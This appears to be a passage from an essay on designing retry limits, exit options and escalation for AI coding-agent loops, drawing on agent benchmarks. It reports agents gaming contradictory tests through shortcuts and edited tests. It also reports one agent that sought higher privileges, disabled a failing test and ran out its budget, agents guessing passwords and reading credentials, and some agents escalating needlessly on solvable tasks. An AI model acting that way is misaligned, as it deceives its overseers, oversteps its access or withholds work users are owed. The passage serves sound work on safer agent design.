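A third attempt is worthwhile once d passes 42%, and a fourth once it passes 89%. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 42–65% of the cheating on SWE-bench, so at best they would justify a third attempt here. If the judge also rejects some honest solutions, each extra attempt gains less, so pₖ should count only the honest solutions that the judge accepts.

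The rule looks only one attempt ahead. This is enough when the chances of a solution keep falling and the hazards rise or stay constant, because once an attempt isn't worth making, every later one is even worse and can't make up the loss. Chow and Robbins called this the monotone case. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, proves that looking one step ahead is optimal in this case if there is a fixed last stage.

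Real loops may not follow this pattern. In one of the chapter's examples, the reward is 1 for stopping at once, 0 for stopping after one step and 2 for stopping after two, so a rule that looks one step ahead stops too early. The same could happen in the invented example without detection. Suppose the third rejection revealed the cause of the bug and raised the fourth attempt's chance of success from 0.03 to 0.40. The third attempt would lose 0.05 on its own, but 88% of the runs that made a third attempt would reach a fourth worth 0.21.

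The rule can err only by stopping too early, because continuing is always right when the next attempt is worth making on its own. A builder can therefore start with the one-step limit and allow an extra attempt when a rejection gives the agent new information.

Estimating the chances and hazards is harder. A builder can do it from trial runs with held-out tests, but late attempts are rare and shortcuts are rarer. In the example with 60% detection, the third attempt stops being worthwhile if its hazard is above 5.8%. In 1,000 trial runs, about 382 would reach that attempt and 15 would take a shortcut there. The 95% interval for the hazard would then run from about 2.4% to 6.4%, which includes 5.8%, so the trials wouldn't settle whether to allow a third attempt. But when a decision is this close, choosing the wrong limit makes little difference.

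### When some of the tests are wrong

A task with contradictory tests has no real solution, so each retry adds only risk and cost. The best retry limit therefore depends on how many such tasks the loop will be given.

The extra submissions in ImpossibleBench, which added 3 passes per 100 ordinary tasks and 5 shortcuts per 100 impossible ones, give a rough idea. If a share q of tasks has contradictory tests, the gain and the harm balance when 3(1 − q) = 5qw, which gives

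q = 3 ÷ (3 + 5w).

The earlier break-even share of 37.5% assumes w = 1. It falls to 16.7% at w = 3 and to 5.7% at w = 10. Gabor and colleagues found that 9 of their 154 hard contest problems (5.8%) were ambiguous. Not all of those were impossible, but a share near 6% seems realistic. A loop that writes payment software might well have a w of 10, and extra submissions would then do slightly more harm than good.

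Detection helps here too, because it reduces w to (1 − d)w. With d = 0.6 and w = 10, the break-even share rises from 5.7% to 13%.

These figures are only a guide. They come from averages over eight models from 2025, and newer models may have quite different rates. The averages compare one submission with up to ten, so they can't show whether three would be better than either. The formula also leaves out running costs. If only two of the three extra passes were real solutions, the break-even share at w = 10 would fall to 3.8%.

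### An exit that the loop accepts

A retry limit ends a run whether or not the agent has understood the problem, while an exit option lets the agent end the run as soon as it finds that no honest solution exists.

The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench already included an instruction to stop if the agent found a flawed test. But the standard loop required a fixed number of turns and answered each failed submission with another report of failed tests. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run immediately by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention` when they found an error in the task.

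When the agents were given a way out, GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate started at 50% and fell much less. Having a way out slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

For GPT-5 and o3, the exit probably reduced cheating far more than a tight retry limit would have. A limit of one submission lowered cheating by only 5 points on average, while the exit lowered it by 45 points for GPT-5 and 37 for o3. The experiment doesn't show whether the exit worked mainly because the new instruction reminded agents that the task might contain errors or because exiting ended the run before they could try anything else.

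*Knowing When to Stop* has newer evidence on a related problem, in which the task is possible but something in the environment blocks the agent. The researchers introduced faults, such as a read-only folder or a missing package, into 102 repair tasks. By the fifth step of one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could make the source folder writable. It then tried to gain those privileges itself, disabled the failing test, and continued until it had used all 80 steps.

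Even in the basic version, agents could end honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified. The other version added an escalation tool, with instructions to use it for lasting problems they couldn't fix. The table covers eight models facing barriers that required outside help.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck | 38.9 | 17.5 |
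| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. All the detected requests came after the agent had enough evidence to tell that it was stuck. But agents usually had that evidence by the eighth step, so the timing alone is weak evidence that being stuck led to the requests. Unsafe requests fell after the researchers added the tool, which is better evidence that some agents overstep because they lack an obvious alternative. However, the researchers added the tool and its instructions together, so their effects can't be separated.

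As in ImpossibleBench, the effect depended on the model. The share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but Qwen3-Coder 30B escalated in only 19.7% of blocked runs. The researchers then added a program that watched for signs of a lasting barrier and reminded Qwen to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. Each accepted escalation led to a repair of the environment, so the share of blocked tasks that Qwen eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

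### Whether the agent stops or escalates

An agent that stops without explaining why has avoided the shortcut, but the user may never learn that the tests contradict each other. *The Troy Moment* suggests that the wording of the instructions can determine whether the agent asks for help.

The experiment used seven ImpossibleBench repair tasks with conflicting tests. Every prompt offered the same seven actions, including escalating and stopping. The first kind of prompt said the tests were off limits but left open how the agent should end the run. The second used ImpossibleBench's wording, which orders the agent to stop if it finds a flawed test. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent escalated, covering only runs that included no claims about other agents.

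| Prompt and tools | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending left open, limited tools | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| Ending left open, full tools | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Order to stop, limited tools | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

Fable seems to have followed the instruction literally. It escalated in every run when the prompt left the ending open and in none when the prompt told it to stop. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, even with so few runs. But the two prompts also differed in other ways, and the paper presents the first row only as a descriptive baseline. The samples for the other two models are too small to show whether wording affected them.

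No model edited the protected test in any of these 46 runs. This is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. The agents also had more help than in an ordinary loop, because the experimenter told them at the start that no change to the source code could satisfy the tests. The count includes only edits to the tests, not special cases added to the source code.

A builder who wants to hear about contradictions should therefore explicitly tell the agent to escalate them. In the rejection message for `minutes`, "explain the contradiction and stop" works if somebody reads the agent's final message. If the loop runs overnight and files its results automatically, "send the contradiction to the user and wait for an answer" is safer.

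### The cost of needless escalation

Agents may also use an exit on tasks they could have finished. In *Knowing When to Stop*, one of the temporary faults cleared after two failed calls, but ten runs with the escalation tool still ended in escalation, without any fix to the code. Nine of them came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The loop could have prevented these escalations by repeating the failed calls before involving the agent.

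The same units as before can show when an exit is worth having. Suppose it prevents 45 shortcuts per 100 impossible tasks, as it did for GPT-5, and causes x needless escalations per 100 solvable ones. It pays if

45qw > x(1 − q).

With 5% impossible tasks and w = 3, the exit is worthwhile as long as x is below about 7. This calculation counts every needless escalation as a lost solution, which is too pessimistic if a person can answer in one line and let the agent continue.

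Frequent requests can also make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run an action. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one such request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to argue for its automatic alternative, but the decline is a problem for any loop that asks often. Users do look harder at some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

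How sure an agent should be before it acts alone depends on the cost of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule. If an agent is right with probability p and a mistake costs m, acting costs (1 − p)m on average. If a person's time costs a, the agent should escalate when

p < 1 − a ÷ m.

When a mistake costs four times as much as asking, for example, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure.

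DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%, so two models from one developer can need very different instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the cost ratio and more room to reason, it chose correctly between acting and escalating 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. An agent in a loop has a harder job because nobody gives it an accuracy figure, and most of the models overestimated their own accuracy.

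A builder comparing instructions needs a measure that penalises both silence and constant questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's questions that concern a real obstacle and the share of real obstacles that the agent asks about. Suppose a set of tasks has five obstacles. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers all five scores 0.40, because only a quarter of its questions were needed. An agent that asks four questions, each about a different obstacle, scores 0.89 even though it misses one.

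*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites data from Baumann and colleagues in which agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. If that is a rate per task, a loop with 5,000 tasks a day would produce roughly 50 to 150 escalations daily, so it matters how quickly a person can act on each one.

*Knowing When to Stop* also examined the quality of these requests. A language-model judge found that 74.1% of 3,149 escalations gave a person enough information to act. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out part of what the agent had already done or checked. The form should therefore ask for this directly. If the tests for `minutes` contradicted each other, a useful request might read:

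> The test file requires `minutes("2h")` to return both 120 and 121. The code returns 120, and all the other tests pass. I have not changed the test file. Which value is correct? I can continue once the file requires only that value.

### Limits in current products

Published limits in agent products mostly count something other than failed attempts at a task. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, counts blocked actions. A classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, any permitted action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. Without the session total, an agent could alternate between permitted and blocked actions indefinitely. If no user is present, repeated blocks end the session.

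Claude Code also lets users write stop hooks, which are scripts that run when the agent tries to finish and can make it continue. A faulty hook can trap the agent in an endless loop. Anthropic's documentation describes a flag that the script can check to see whether the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook, and if so, let it finish. Newer versions of Claude Code also end the turn after stop hooks block the agent from finishing eight times in a row.

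*PAST-Bench* (2026) lists the limits of several other agent programs as its researchers ran them. The table combines these with the limits in Claude Code and in Joshi's loop, Crewroom.

| Program | What it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Blocked actions | 3 in a row or 20 in a session |
| Claude Code, stop hooks | Blocked attempts to finish | 8 in a row |
| Hermes | Rounds and time | 50 rounds or 300 seconds |
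| nanobot | Rounds and time | 30 rounds or 300 seconds |
| Agent-Zero | Time | 1,200 seconds |
| Crewroom | Steps | About 100 steps |

Hermes, nanobot and Agent-Zero also retry failed calls to the model two or three times, but those retries handle connection problems, not poor work by the agent. None of these sources reports how the developers chose the numbers or how many shortcuts a different limit would prevent. A limit of 50 rounds leaves room for many failed test runs, so it does much more to control the budget than to stop the agent from taking shortcuts to pass the tests.

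A coding loop could adapt auto mode's two counts to rejections. The first would count rejections since the last one that revealed something new, such as a different failing input, and the second would count all rejections in the run. When either count reached its limit, the loop would ask the agent for an honest report instead of another attempt. For `minutes`, the first count would reset after the second rejection, because the 1.5 returned for "1:30" is new evidence. Resubmitting the right-to-left rule with new variable names would produce the same failure, so both counts would rise.
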